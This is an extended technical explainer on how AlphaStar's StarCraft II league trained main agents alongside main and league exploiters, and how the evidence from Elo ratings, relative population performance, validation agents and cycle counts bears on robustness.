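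The main agents change by training against the frozen copy. Suppose the league has 400 players, 60 of them past main exploiters, and a main agent beats the new copy 25% of the time and every other player 95% of the time. With f_hard and p = 2, the new copy is the opponent in 36% of the games that the main agent plays by PFSP against the whole league, or 18% of all the main agent's games. It is also the opponent in most of the 15% of games reserved for past main exploiters and forgotten players, which adds another 12%. In total, the main agent plays about 30% of its games against this one player.

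In those games, the main agent learns to send a worker round its base early or to keep a few soldiers at home. When it beats the copy 60% of the time, it plays the copy in about 7% of its games, and when it wins 95% of the time, in about 0.1%. These figures assume that the reserved 15% has by then gone back to self-play. The copy stays in the league for the rest of training, in case the main agent later stops checking for cannons.

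The paper does not define a "strong" exploiter for the reserved 15%, but DI-engine's version checks for opponents in a fixed order. It first looks for a past main exploiter that beats the main agent too often, which a code comment suggests means the main agent wins less than 30% of the time. If there is none, it looks for an older copy of a main agent that the current agent no longer beats reliably. If it finds neither, the main agent uses the game for self-play. On this reading, the reserve gives main agents practice against opponents they are struggling badly with, and ordinary PFSP handles the rest.

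Meanwhile the exploiter, reset to the level of a decent amateur, starts searching for a winning strategy again. If the main agents have learned to stop the cannon rush, it has to find another strategy before its next deadline. If it doesn't find one, the league still saves a copy, which the main agents beat easily and therefore rarely play.

### The life of a league exploiter

A league exploiter also starts from the supervised agent, but it draws its opponents from every frozen player: past main agents, past main exploiters and past league exploiters, including its own earlier copies. It weights these opponents with the default function, f_hard.

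A new league exploiter can lose most of its games at first. Suppose it wins half of its games against 100 early players and none against 300 later ones. With p = 2, each early player has a weight of 0.25 and each later one a weight of 1, so only about 8% of its games are against opponents it has any chance of beating. A main exploiter in the same position would play nearly all its practice games against opponents it could sometimes beat. The paper doesn't explain why league exploiters have no easier curriculum. But if each one loses so many games before it becomes competent, it makes sense not to discard its progress too often.

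The league saves a copy of the league exploiter after 2 billion steps, or sooner if the exploiter beats every player in the league in over 70% of games. With hundreds of players, this is extremely difficult, because falling short against a single opponent is enough to miss the threshold. After the copy is saved, the exploiter has a 25% chance of being reset to the supervised agent. Otherwise it continues training, against a league that now includes its latest copy and any new copies from the other learners.

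On average, a league exploiter therefore adds four copies of itself to the league between restarts. If it adds each copy at the deadline, it trains for 8 billion steps, twice the longest that a main exploiter can train between restarts. Some runs last much longer, since the chance of adding eight copies in a row without a restart is about 10%. A league exploiter can use this time to learn a strategy that takes a lot of skill, or to switch strategies as the league learns to beat its current one.

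The main agents play against a league exploiter's frozen copy through PFSP, as they do with any other frozen player, but the copy is not included in the reserved 15% of games. In the numerical example above, the same attack from a league exploiter would have taken up 18% of the main agent's games instead of 30%.

### Weaknesses that only one type would find

The larger pool of opponents changes which attacks an exploiter learns. Suppose the main agents are weak against both the cannon rush and a fleet of aircraft, which takes a long time to learn to use well. The league also contains some old players that attack very early and easily beat the cannon rush because it leaves its user's base undefended. The table gives invented win rates for each plan.

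| | Against current main agents | Against old players that attack early |
|---|---|---|
| Cannon rush | 80% | 15% |
| Aircraft, first attempts | 10% | 10% |
| Aircraft, after long practice | 75% | 75% |

A main exploiter never plays against the old players. It learns the cannon rush, the easier of the two strategies, and restarts once it reaches the 70% win rate. By training against its saved copy, the main agents learn to counter cannons but not aircraft.

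A league exploiter that tried the cannon rush would soon give it up. If both columns have the same number of players, f_hard with p = 2 assigns about 95% of its games to the old players, who beat it 85% of the time. Training then favours almost anything that does better against an early attack. The league exploiter may settle on a plan that is safe against the old players but harmless to the main agents, and therefore not useful. But if it survives the early attacks and keeps improving its aircraft through several copies, it eventually has a strategy that neither group can beat.

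A league exploiter could not find the cannon rush even in principle, because the rush does not beat the whole league. Aircraft beat the main agents as well as everyone else, so a main exploiter with enough time could find them too. It is less likely to do so because it stops at the first attack that works and always loses its progress when it restarts. After the main agents have learned to deal with cannons, a later main exploiter might try aircraft, but it would have to master them from scratch within 4 billion steps.

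Vinyals and colleagues call the league exploiters' targets "global blind spots". These can develop when every player in the league starts from similar habits. For example, if no player has ever attacked with aircraft, none has had a reason to build defences against them, and more games among the existing players would not reveal the problem.

### Why exploiters may be fragile

Main exploiters can resemble C in the five-strategy game, which beats all the older strategies and always loses to G. The cannon-rushing exploiter loses to any opponent who attacks early, but it never meets one in training, so it has no reason to learn to defend itself. Vinyals and colleagues accept this weakness in both types of exploiter, which they expect to find specialist strategies quickly but not necessarily to be robust. League exploiters face a wider range of opponents, so they have to be somewhat more robust,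 but they too only need to beat strategies already in the league.

A fragile exploiter's attack is still a problem for the main agent, because human opponents can also use an attack that would fail against someone who knew it was coming. Making the exploiter more robust would take more training time and might push it towards the safe, ordinary play that the main agents can already handle.

DeepMind's October post compares exploiters to friends who help a StarCraft player train. Such a friend may repeatedly play one unpleasant strategy so that the player learns to beat it, without trying to be the best player overall.

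Training against a strong all-round opponent makes a main agent slightly better in general, which self-play already does. An exploiter only has to be good at one thing, so it can beat the main agent even with a much lower rating. Its wins reveal a specific weakness that hundreds of games against a good all-round opponent might never expose.

A main exploiter stops training once it beats each main agent in more than 70% of games, which does not make it an exact best response. If there are no draws, winning 70% of games is a payoff of 0.4, so each main agent's exploitability at that moment is at least 0.4 and could be as high as 1. With more training, the exploiter might have reached 95%, or a different attack might win every game. Stopping early gets the attack to the main agents sooner but leaves the full size of the weakness unmeasured.

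The exploiters differ from best responses in several other ways. A main exploiter trains against three agents at once, so it has to compromise if the ideal attacks on them differ. These agents also change while it learns. The penalty for departing from the supervised agent makes the exploiter less likely to discover or perfect an attack that no human would try. So if a main exploiter reaches its deadline with a win rate of 40%, the main agents may still have a serious weakness.

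### Why exploiters start again

Training would give an exploiter that never restarted little incentive to find a second attack. Once it had learned the cannon rush, its network would be specialised in that attack, so when the main agents began to defend against it, small changes such as hiding the cannons better would usually increase its wins sooner than a completely different plan. The exploiter could end up competing with the main agents over this one strategy for a long time, and it might gradually lose other skills it had learned from human games, such as handling aircraft.

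Restarting an exploiter from a supervised agent restores these skills. According to Vinyals and colleagues, the supervised agents can build every unit in the game and vary their play from one game to the next, so a restarted exploiter begins with many possible attacks at a basic level. The main agents have usually changed since the exploiter last started, so a plan that failed against them then may work now.

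When an exploiter restarts, it loses everything it has learned about playing well, including skills that would be useful for any attack. As the main agents get stronger, it spends more of its limited time between restarts catching up with them. This may bias main exploiters towards attacks that are quick to learn and end the game early, since a long, complicated strategy gives a less skilled player more chances to fall behind. The league exploiters' 25% chance of restarting is a compromise that gives them more time to develop difficult strategies, but they may keep using an old one for longer.

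Main agents never restart from the supervised network, because they would lose the defences they have accumulated against hundreds of earlier players and have to learn them again.

Some evidence suggests that exploiters explored more widely than main agents. Vinyals and colleagues counted the units that the Protoss agents built during training and found that exploiters, unlike main agents, moved rapidly between combinations of units. The restarts were intended to have this effect, but the exploiters' different opponents could also have caused it. The researchers do not report an experiment in which exploiters kept their opponents but never restarted, so it is hard to say how much the restarts contributed.

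### The scale of the league

The league trained twelve agents at a time: one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each of StarCraft's three races. Training lasted 44 days. Each agent used 32 of Google's third-generation TPUs (chips built for neural networks) and played about 16,000 games in parallel, for a league total of 384 TPUs and about 192,000 simultaneous games. A central coordinator kept a table of estimated win rates, assigned opponents and restarted the exploiters.

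Nine of the twelve learners were exploiters. To make the main agents more robust, DeepMind therefore devoted three quarters of its training hardware, a large share, to agents that would never play a human. With the same hardware, it could have trained four times as many main agents or given the existing ones far more games.

The rules also allow a rough estimate of who was in the league by the end. An agent processed about 50,000 steps per second, so 2 billion steps took about 11 hours. This fits a detail in the paper's analysis of the league, in which main agent number 40 appeared on day 20, or about two copies a day. At that rate, each main agent left about 88 copies in 44 days. If every exploiter ran until its deadline, the totals would be as follows:

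| Type | Learners | Copies per learner | Total copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents | 3 | 88 | 264 |
| Main exploiters | 3 | 44 | 132 |
| League exploiters | 6 | 88 | 528 |
| All | 12 | | 924 |

The actual number of players was almost 900, close to this rough estimate. The estimate suggests that about 70% of the players in the final league were exploiters, and more than half were league exploiters.

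The estimate also shows that the league could have reached this size even if no exploiter had passed its 70% test. Vinyals and colleagues do not report how many passed, and the estimate is too rough to work it out. A large number of exploiters in the league therefore does not mean an equally large number of successful exploits. Some were presumably dangerous to the main agents, and others had run out of training time.

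### The league of January 2019

The version of AlphaStar that played Wünsch and Komincz in December 2018 came from an earlier league without these three fixed types. According to DeepMind's January 2019 announcement, new competitors branched from some of the existing ones at each iteration. The new competitors started with their parents' networks and kept learning, while the originals stayed in the league as frozen opponents.

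Each competitor had its own learning objective. One might have to beat a particular competitor, which made it a forerunner of the main exploiter, while another might have to beat a whole range of competitors and build more of a certain unit. DeepMind adjusted these objectives, and the probability of meeting each opponent, as training went on. Rewarding competitors for building a certain unit added some variety to the league even when ordinary winning strategies did not use that unit, but a person or an automated process had to choose which units to encourage.

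The patent application *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Matchmaking Policies* (Silver, Vinyals and Jaderberg, 2020) describes a more abstract version of the scheme. In a pool of learning and frozen agents, every learner has its own probability distribution over opponents and may have its own internal rewards. When a learner has trained for a set time or reached a set level of performance, the system saves a frozen copy. It can then restart the learner from another agent in the pool and change its rewards and opponents. In one example, a learner trains only against agents that use risky, surprising strategies so that it learns to defend against them. This is close to the idea of an exploiter, though the application does not use that word.

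The October league fits this general description. Among other changes, DeepMind reduced the many possible combinations of opponents, rewards and restarts to three fixed roles, and always restarted exploiters from the supervised agent rather than another member of the pool.

| | January 2019 | October 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Races | Protoss only | All three |
| New learners | Branched from existing competitors | The same 12 learners throughout, with exploiters restarting from the supervised agent |
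| Objectives | Personal, and adjusted during training | Three fixed roles |
| Training | 14 days, 16 TPUs per agent | 44 days, 32 TPUs per agent |
| Agents that played humans | Several, drawn from the league's equilibrium mixture | The final main agent for each race |

According to DeepMind's October post, the new league ran fully automatically and started only from supervised agents, whereas earlier work had also used agents from past experiments. This makes the final result easier to interpret, since everything the October agents learned came from human replays or the 44 days of league training.

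The last row of the table matters most for exploitability. In January, DeepMind calculated the Nash equilibrium of the league and drew agents from this mixture without replacement, so a human playing a series of games met a different agent each time. A weakness found in one game might not be there in the next. This approach was also closer to the theory of fictitious play and double oracle.

By October, one neural network per race had to replace the whole mixture of agents. DeepMind used human data to keep many strategies in that network, and exploiters to remove weaknesses that an opponent could otherwise exploit in every game.

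## The evidence that exploiters made AlphaStar harder to beat

DeepMind used three quarters of its league hardware for exploiters, but it reports no full-size league without them for comparison. In one small experiment, Vinyals and colleagues added exploiters to a league in stages. This experiment matters most because it is the only one that compares leagues with and without exploiters. They also took several measurements of how the full league changed over 44 days, but any change could also have come from the rest of the training.

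### Adding exploiters to a small league

Like the comparison of self-play with PFSP, the experiment used a reduced setting of one map, Protoss against Protoss, and 10 billion training steps. At the usual speed of 50,000 steps per second, that takes a little over two days. The first league had only main agents, which split their games evenly between self-play and PFSP. The second added main exploiters, and the third added league exploiters as well. The researchers rated each league's main agents against a fixed set of test opponents and computed each league's relative population performance (RPP), a comparison of whole leagues explained below.

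| League | Elo of the main agents | RPP of the league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Main exploiters raised the rating by 153 points and league exploiters by another 131. For comparison, the strategy statistic z, which steers agents towards human build orders, added 140 points in the same setting.

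Each rating is based on 11,000 games, so luck in the test games should account for only about ten points. Luck in training is harder to judge, as in the comparison of self-play with PFSP, because the paper gives a single figure per league. Vinyals's *Reporting Summary* (2019), a checklist that *Nature* publishes with its papers, mentions three independent experiments, one for each race. But these seem to be the online matches against humans, and the agents for all three races came from a single league.

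It is tempting to turn the rating gaps into win rates, but the paper offers two conversions that disagree. It gives the probability that a player rated r1 beats a player rated r2 as

1 / (1 + e^(−(r1 − r2)/400)) ≈ Φ((r1 − r2)/400)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The two sides are not very close:

| Rating gap | Logistic formula (left) | Normal approximation (right) |
|---|---|---|
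| 153, from main exploiters | 59% | 65% |
| 131, from league exploiters | 58% | 63% |
| 284, from both | 67% | 76% |

The usual chess formula, which has 10 in place of e, would give 84% for the last row. All of these percentages are predictions based on games against other opponents, since the paper reports no direct matches between the main agents of the three leagues. By either formula, the agent trained with both kinds of exploiter should win clearly more than half the time.

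The choice of test opponents may exaggerate this advantage. The opponents were the 17 agents trained to follow particular human strategies, plus the first 20 Protoss main agents and the first 20 Protoss league exploiters from the full league. Assuming one agent per strategy, 40 of the 57 came from a league with exploiters. An agent that has practised against league exploiters is better prepared for the ones in the test than an agent that has never faced any.

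The paper does not break the ratings down by opponent, so the size of this advantage is unknown. By the logistic formula, gaining 131 rating points from an even score raises the average win rate by about 8 percentage points. The agent could have achieved that by raising its win rate against the 20 league exploiters by 23 percentage points while doing no better against the other 37 opponents.

Even then, the result would be informative, because the main agents in the small league had never played these exploiters and so must have learned defences that carried over from one league's exploiters to another's. But the exploiters in both leagues used the same learning algorithm and started from a network that imitated humans, so their attacks may have resembled each other more than they resembled what a determined human would try. The test exploiters were also early ones. The full league had two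 Protoss league exploiters, each adding a copy about every 11 hours, so the first 20 copies would have appeared within about five days.

The experiment also does not show whether exploiters were the best use of the hardware. The paper does not make clear whether the limit of 10 billion steps applied to each agent or to the whole league. If it applied to each agent, the leagues with exploiters used more computation, and a fairer comparison would have been with a league that used the same amount by training extra main agents. The researchers also did not test league exploiters without main exploiters, so the 131 points measure only what league exploiters add to a league that already has main exploiters.

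### Relative population performance

Elo rates the main agents by their average results. RPP compares two whole populations, assuming each side chooses its players optimally. Balduzzi and colleagues introduced it for games where ratings are misleading.

Suppose league A meets league B, and each side secretly picks one of its players for the match. Let P_ij be the probability that player i of league A beats player j of league B. This is a small game in its own right, with an equilibrium in which A picks player i with probability p_i and B picks player j with probability q_j. RPP is the share of games that A then wins:

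RPP(A, B) = sum over all i and j of p_i × P_ij × q_j

An RPP of 50% means the leagues are evenly matched. The table below gives invented win rates for two players in league A against three in league B.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, a main agent | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| A2, an exploiter | 20% | 90% | 100% |

If all pairs met equally often, A would win 67% of games. But B3 always loses, so B has no reason to pick it. In equilibrium, A picks A1 70% of the time and A2 30%, B picks B1 60% of the time and B2 40%, and A wins 48% of games. RPP excludes wins against players that a sensible opponent would leave out, so weak players in the other league can't inflate it the way they can inflate an average.

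Without A2, B can pick B2 every time, and A's RPP drops to 30%. Adding the exploiter therefore raises the RPP by 18 points, even though the main agent A1 is unchanged and still loses 70% of its games to B2. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that adding players to a population can never lower its RPP, because the new players never have to be picked.

This makes the rise from 6% to 62% harder to interpret. The larger leagues could field exploiters as well as main agents, so some of the improvement may come from having more kinds of player to choose from. AlphaStar's human opponents faced only a main agent. The Elo ratings do not have this problem because they cover only main agents.

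The low figures are more informative than the high one. If the main-agent league can win only 6% of games with its best mixture, then the opposing population has a reply that wins at least 94% of games against any player or mixture of players in that league. Ignoring draws, the opponent's payoff is at least 0.88, so every main agent in the league has an exploitability of at least 0.88, where 1 is the maximum. The same calculation gives a lower bound of 0.30 for the league with main exploiters. For the league with both kinds of exploiter it gives −0.24, which is uninformative because exploitability is never negative. The opposing population failed to exploit that league's best mixture, but it might still have been able to exploit the main agent alone, as B2 exploits A1.

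Vinyals and colleagues do not say which population the three leagues faced. If all three faced the same population, it cannot have been one of the three leagues, because a league scores exactly 50% against itself. The choice of population matters because a league can have a low RPP simply because its opponents were better. Balduzzi and colleagues show that in a game where one rating per player determines the results, RPP only compares the best player on each side.

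Superior strength is unlikely to explain the whole difference, though. If ratings alone determined results, going from 6% to 62% against the same opponents would take a gain of about 1,300 Elo points by the logistic formula, or 740 by the normal approximation. The main agents gained only 284. So the exploiters had an effect that is barely visible in the ratings, either by removing serious weaknesses from the main agents or by adding specialists to the league that could play in their place. The paper doesn't report an RPP for the main agents alone, which would have helped distinguish these explanations.

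### Seventeen strategies the league did not train against

Vinyals and colleagues prepared a separate set of opponents, called validation agents, for the full league. They picked 17 strategies by hand, including a cannon rush and early flying units, and trained agents to follow them by fixing the strategy statistic z. This training used only main agents, with no exploiters. The validation agents never joined the league, so AlphaStar's main agents could not practise against them.

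As training went on, the main agents of all three races beat a growing share of the validation agents. The caption of the paper's chart mistakenly describes the rising line as the share of validation agents that beat the main agents, but the axis label and the main text describe it correctly.

This test avoids one weakness of the Elo comparison, because none of these opponents came from a league with exploiters. Success here suggests that AlphaStar's defences worked outside the league.

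The strategies may not have been new to AlphaStar, though the caption calls them unseen. The main agents also received rewards for following build orders from human games, and the paper doesn't say that the researchers removed the 17 strategies from that data. If those games included cannon rushes, the main agents may have sometimes tried them and so faced them in self-play.

The scoring is also coarse, because a main agent "beats" a strategy if it wins more than 80 of 160 games, so 81 wins count as much as 160. A main agent could lose every game to one of the 17 strategies and still score 94%. An average win rate can hide the same weakness, but a worst-case win rate across the 17 would have revealed it. Human players beat AlphaStar with cannon rushes, even though the cannon rush was one of the 17.

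The validation agents also stayed the same while the main agents improved. Better unit control and a better economy help against almost any fixed opponent, so the share of strategies beaten would probably have risen in a league of main agents alone. The chart has no line for such a league, so readers cannot tell how much of the rise the exploiters caused.

### An equilibrium among the league's own players

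A general improvement in skill could hide old weaknesses, for example if the newest main agent had forgotten how to beat an exploiter from a month earlier. Vinyals and colleagues checked for this by treating the choice of a player from the league as a game and computing its equilibrium at each point in training. The equilibrium put most of its weight on recent players. Main agent number 40 entered it when the league saved that agent on day 20 and dropped out five days later, by which time newer agents completely dominated it.

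Players from earlier in training had only small probabilities in the equilibrium, so the newer agents had apparently kept or replaced most of the defences they needed against them. If training had been going in circles, the older players would have kept larger probabilities. For example, if an exploiter from day 10 could still beat the best main agent of day 40 most of the time, the equilibrium could not consist of that main agent alone, because the other side would reply with the exploiter. It would have to include the exploiter, a player that beats the exploiter, or both.

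This is good evidence against forgetting, but it only measures how exploitable an agent is by players already in the league. Each row and column of the table represents a frozen player, so the table leaves out any attack that no agent has learned. In the double oracle example, C looked completely dominant only because G was not yet on the list.

However long a league ran, each new main agent could beat all earlier agents and replace them in the equilibrium, yet still lose to some attack that the exploiters had missed.

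The exploiters make AlphaStar's equilibrium more meaningful than it would be in a league of only main agents. Nine of the twelve learners were exploiters, trained to find strategies that beat existing players, and each success would have added a player to the payoff table that could upset the equilibrium. The reassurance this gives depends on how well they searched.

### Cycles among exploiters and main agents

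In the full table of results, Vinyals and colleagues counted around 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter and around 200 that included only main agents, counting only cycles with win rates of at least 70%.

The raw counts exaggerate the contrast, because the league had far more triples with an exploiter than without one. Omidshafiei, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) analysed the table in *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* and report that it has 888 players, which makes about 116 million possible triples. The AlphaStar paper shows only the Protoss part of the table, but its cycle count must include other players too. At most about a quarter of the triples in any group can be cycles, so a group needs more than 400 players to have 3,000,000 cycles. If the Protoss players are a third of the league, there are only 296 of them.

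By the earlier estimate, about 264 of the players were main agents, which makes 3 million triples.

| Triples | Cycles found | Possible triples, estimated | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With at least one exploiter | 3,000,000 | 113 million | 1 in 38 |
| Main agents only | 200 | 3 million | 1 in 15,000 |

So a triple with an exploiter was about 400 times as likely to be a cycle as one without, rather than 15,000 times, as the raw counts might suggest. Luck in the games can hardly explain a difference that large. The analysis of the league used around 130 million games, according to Vinyals's checklist. If they were spread evenly, each pair of players played about 330 games, enough that one of two equal players would extremely rarely win 70% of them by chance.

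The main agents formed a near-perfect ladder partly because each copy continued training from the previous one and practised against all the older ones. Main exploiters did not practise against one another, and they could pass their test while losing to half the league. Even the small league without exploiters, whose agents used the mixture of PFSP and self-play, showed little forgetting, so the ladder is weak evidence that the exploiters were useful.

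The cycles are better evidence that exploiters did something distinctive. The exploiters had unusual strengths and weaknesses, so they gave the main agents opponents that the main agents would not have produced themselves. Vinyals and colleagues report that recent main agents consistently beat older exploiters as well as older main agents, so most of these opponents stopped being dangerous to later main agents.

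Omidshafiei and colleagues found a similar division by grouping players with similar results. Three of the groups contained mostly weak players from early in training, and another consisted mainly of specialised exploiters. The strongest two contained mostly league exploiters and main agents, with the main agents generally ahead. That fits the idea that league exploiters, which faced every kind of opponent, became better all-round players than main exploiters did. When the researchers repeated the analysis without the weak early groups, they found a series of progressively stronger players and one outlier, whose agent type they don't give, that clearly beat several of the groups.

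*Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) classifies the league's results. The most common pattern is dominance, where one choice is better whatever the opponent does, but a significant part is cyclic.

These patterns describe the players that DeepMind trained, and StarCraft itself may be more cyclic. Omidshafiei and colleagues make this point about their own analysis, and their results for Go illustrate it. They found no cycles among seven versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, but they found strong cycles in a deliberately varied set of strategies for Go on a 3×3 board, including some that tried to lose. The boards differ, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, agents trained to win can form a clear ranking even when the game they play has many cycles.

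### Why the main exploiters' ratings fell

During the 44 days, the main agents' ratings rose steadily for all three races, while the main exploiters' ratings fell. Vinyals and colleagues take this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. If the main agents fixed their obvious weaknesses between day 5 and day 40, a main exploiter that starts from the supervised agent on day 40 should have a harder time beating them than one that starts on day 5.

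But the researchers rated every frozen player against the entire league, which had hundreds of opponents, so a main exploiter's results against its three targets had very little influence on its rating. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* mentions AlphaStar's exploiters as an example of agents that meet their training goal with a strategy that may be very weak in general. An exploiter with a low rating could therefore have fully succeeded against its targets.

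Success could even lower an exploiter's rating. An exploiter that found a very effective trick and passed its 70% test after 1 billion steps would enter the league with a quarter of the training of one that ran until the deadline, and it would probably be worse at everything else.

The exploiters' search may also have become weaker relative to the main agents, because each restart left them further behind. By day 4, a main agent had trained for about 17 billion steps, so an exploiter, limited to 4 billion, could have almost a quarter as much training. By day 44, the main agent had trained for 190 billion steps, and an exploiter could have only about a fiftieth as much. A late exploiter might fail because it could not control its units well enough to carry out an attack, even if the main agent could not have defended against it. A human professional, whose skills are not reset every few days,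 might be able to carry out the same attack.

Win rates against the current main agents, and the number of exploiters that passed the 70% test each week, would show whether the exploiters were failing more often, but not why. Finding out why would require attacking the same main agents with stronger exploiters, which had more training or better guidance about what to try. If those also failed, the case for robustness would be much stronger. ROA-Star's designers, who built a later StarCraft program, tested how much the strength of the exploiters matters.

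## Which strategies the exploiters could and could not find

How well a league protects its main agents depends on coverage, the share of an opponent's possible strategies that the agents met in some form during training. AlphaStar widened coverage mainly through exploiters, but an exploiter can find only strategies that reinforcement learning can reach from its starting point before its deadline.

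A rough calculation shows how tight this limit is. AlphaStar looked at the game every 370 milliseconds on average, so a ten-minute game has about 1,600 steps. A main exploiter's 4 billion steps therefore come to about 2.5 million games, or half that if the total counts both times the learner uses each game. Suppose an attack requires ten unusual decisions in a row. If the supervised agent makes each one with probability 0.5, it completes the attack about once in 1,000 games, which gives the exploiter plenty of examples to learn from. With a probability of 0.1, the rate falls to once in 10 billion games, and the exploiter will almost certainly reach its deadline without completing the attack once.

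Reinforcement learning can also learn an attack piece by piece, as long as each piece wins a few more games by itself. Many StarCraft attacks don't meet this condition. For example, sending a worker across the map to build cannons is a waste until the cannons are finished.

Training drifts towards whatever is easiest to improve, which narrows the search for strategies further. This may have happened when Vinyals and colleagues doubled the number of actions an agent could take per minute, and its Elo rating fell from 1,540 to 1,411. They suggest that the agent's training may have gone more towards precise control of its units than towards diverse strategies.

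### Three uses of human data

DeepMind used human games to help the league's agents find more strategies. The supervised agents learned first from 971,000 replays by players in the top 22%, then from 16,000 games won by much stronger players.

| Use of human data | What it does | Which agents get it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting parameters | The agent begins with the supervised agent's network | All, and exploiters again whenever they restart |
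| Penalty | The agent loses reward when its action probabilities differ from the supervised agent's | All |
| Strategy statistic z | The agent gains reward for following the build order and units of a particular human game | Main agents |

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If the supervised agent chooses one building 90% of the time and another 10%, an agent that shifts to 80% and 20% has a divergence of about 0.04, while one that shifts to 10% and 90% has a divergence of 1.76. So an agent can try the rarer building a bit more often with little penalty, but the penalty for choosing it most of the time is roughly forty times as large.

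An exploiter has to commit to an attack, and how much the penalty hinders it depends on whether humans use that attack. The penalty compares the two agents in each situation, and a human who already has a worker and a cannon beside the enemy base usually builds another cannon. An exploiter that learns the cannon rush is therefore penalized mostly for the decision to start it. An exploiter with a plan that no human follows is penalized at every stage, because each stage departs from human habits.

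The statistic z lists the first 20 buildings and units that a player made in one human game, along with the units, buildings and upgrades that appeared later. The extra reward for build order depends on the edit distance between this list and what the main agent built, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. Because the league drew z at random, main agents kept practising many human strategies, including ones that were not winning at the time. Exploiters, which were responsible for finding new attacks, had no such list and therefore the least guidance about what to try.

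### How much the human data helped

Vinyals and colleagues measured the three uses by adding them one at a time, in the same small setting as their other comparisons.

| Agent | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no human data | 149 |
| Supervised agent, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the supervised agent's parameters | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty | 1,400 |
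| The same, with the penalty and z | 1,540 |

On this scale, a program that never acts is rated 0 and StarCraft II's built-in "very easy" opponent is rated 418. After ten billion training steps without human data, the agent was therefore far weaker than that opponent. It might have improved with more training, but an exploiter has less than half as many steps before its deadline.

The third row is more surprising. Starting from a competent imitation of human play, reinforcement learning added only 84 points without the penalty, compared with 464 with it. This may be because an agent without the penalty soon specialises in a few plans that beat its current opponents and loses the rest of what it learned from humans. The penalty would then help by preserving those other strategies, even though it also discourages every departure from human play.

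This experiment used only main agents, so it gives little direct evidence about exploiters. An exploiter has the first two kinds of help, like the agent with 1,400 points, but it has a different task and starts over every day or two on average. The test also favoured the use of human data, because the opponents all descended from supervised agents. A good rating therefore means doing well against broadly human play.

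That was a sensible test for DeepMind's purpose, since AlphaStar's opponents would be human. Vinyals and colleagues state that they used human data partly to encourage robust behaviour against likely human play. Human data let the exploiters search a much wider range of strategies than random trial and error could, but it also centred the search on what humans already did. The exploiters could find common attacks more easily than rare ones, and an attack that makes sense only against a computer program's quirks might not appear in the replays at all.

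### How many strategies a population needs

No league could cover every strategy in StarCraft. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* proves this by constructing a huge set of strategies, each with its own number. At the start of a game, both players signal their numbers through harmless moves. They then look up the winner in a table, and the loser gives up. Because the table can contain anything, the strategies can beat one another in any pattern, including one enormous cycle. In ten minutes of StarCraft, each player can signal at least 36,000 bits, enough to distinguish 2 to the power of 36,000 strategies.

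Nobody uses such strategies, and they would be weak. The paper's hypothesis is that cycles are most common at intermediate skill levels and become rarer towards the top, because strong players rely more on skill and less on a style that happens to beat their opponent's. If skill is plotted vertically and the variety of styles is shown as width, the shape resembles a spinning top, thin at both ends and thick in the middle.

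In a simplified version of this picture, a game's strategies fall into layers, and each strategy beats every strategy in the layers below. Suppose a learner keeps a population of strategies and looks for a new one that beats all of them. The new strategy cannot come from a layer below the population's strongest member, because it would lose to that member. It can come from the same layer, as paper does when the population contains only rock. But if the population already includes that whole layer, the new strategy must come from a higher one, because no strategy can beat itself.

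If the population's strongest member has reached a layer above the widest one, the population must be at least as large as that layer. If every member is still below the widest layer, the population must be as large as the widest layer. Imitating human play also helps by starting the learner in the upper layers, where it has fewer styles to cover. A learner that starts from random play must first get through the wide middle layers.

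Nobody can count the strategies in a layer of StarCraft without searching the entire game, so we can't use the argument to determine whether almost 900 players were enough. Evidence from human games supports the general shape, which *JiangJun* (2023) found in online games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) tested the link with population size on real chess data and found that the smallest population that worked did not always match the largest group of cyclic strategies.

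Real games also lack such neat layers, so *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* proves a similar result for what it calls Nash clusters. The first cluster contains every strategy with positive probability in the game's equilibrium. Removing those strategies and solving the remaining game gives the second cluster, and so on. If a population contains a whole cluster, any strategy that beats every member comes from a stronger cluster. The paper interprets AlphaStar's exploiters as an attempt to fill in the current cluster so that the main agents can improve only by moving to a stronger one.

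An agent in a higher cluster can still lose to a strategy in a lower one. Suppose rock-paper-scissors has a fourth move that always beats rock and always loses to paper and scissors. The equilibrium is still to play rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each, because the fourth move loses a third of a point on average against that mixture. The fourth move therefore belongs to a weaker cluster, even though it beats rock. If the final agent is the equivalent of rock, an opponent can exploit it with a strategy that is poor in general. Clusters rank groups of strategies that can cover for one another, but AlphaStar entered only one main agent for each race.

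### A league that found two attacks

*TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes an attempt by Tencent researchers to reproduce AlphaStar's league with much less hardware. Their system generated games at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and learned from them at about 1/30. To compensate, they trained only Zerg against Zerg on one map. Their league had one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters.

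In several attempts, the main agent settled within a few days on either an early rush with zerglings, which are fast ground units that take few resources to build, or an early push with roaches, which are sturdier. The whole league, exploiters included, built only a narrow range of units. The researchers suspect that the agents did not explore enough.

The exploiters' deadlines were part of the problem. At this speed, an exploiter would have needed more than ten days for the 4 billion steps that AlphaStar's main exploiters had. With far fewer steps, a restarted exploiter could hardly catch up with the main agent, and it fell further behind as training went on. It also started from a supervised agent that was weaker than AlphaStar's. These limits favour quick attacks, which a half-trained exploiter can still carry out. Zerg against Zerg may also offer fewer viable plans than a league with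 three races.

Han and colleagues responded by giving the exploiters different starting points. They trained the supervised agent further on each of six subsets of the human replays, which produced six supervised agents that each leaned towards a different plan. Four subsets featured a particular unit or upgrade, such as the mutalisk, a flying unit. The fifth featured the Nydus Network, which moves an army through tunnels, and the sixth featured an early attack with workers. An exploiter that started from the mutalisk agent no longer had to discover mutalisks by chance, and could use its training budget to learn to win with them.

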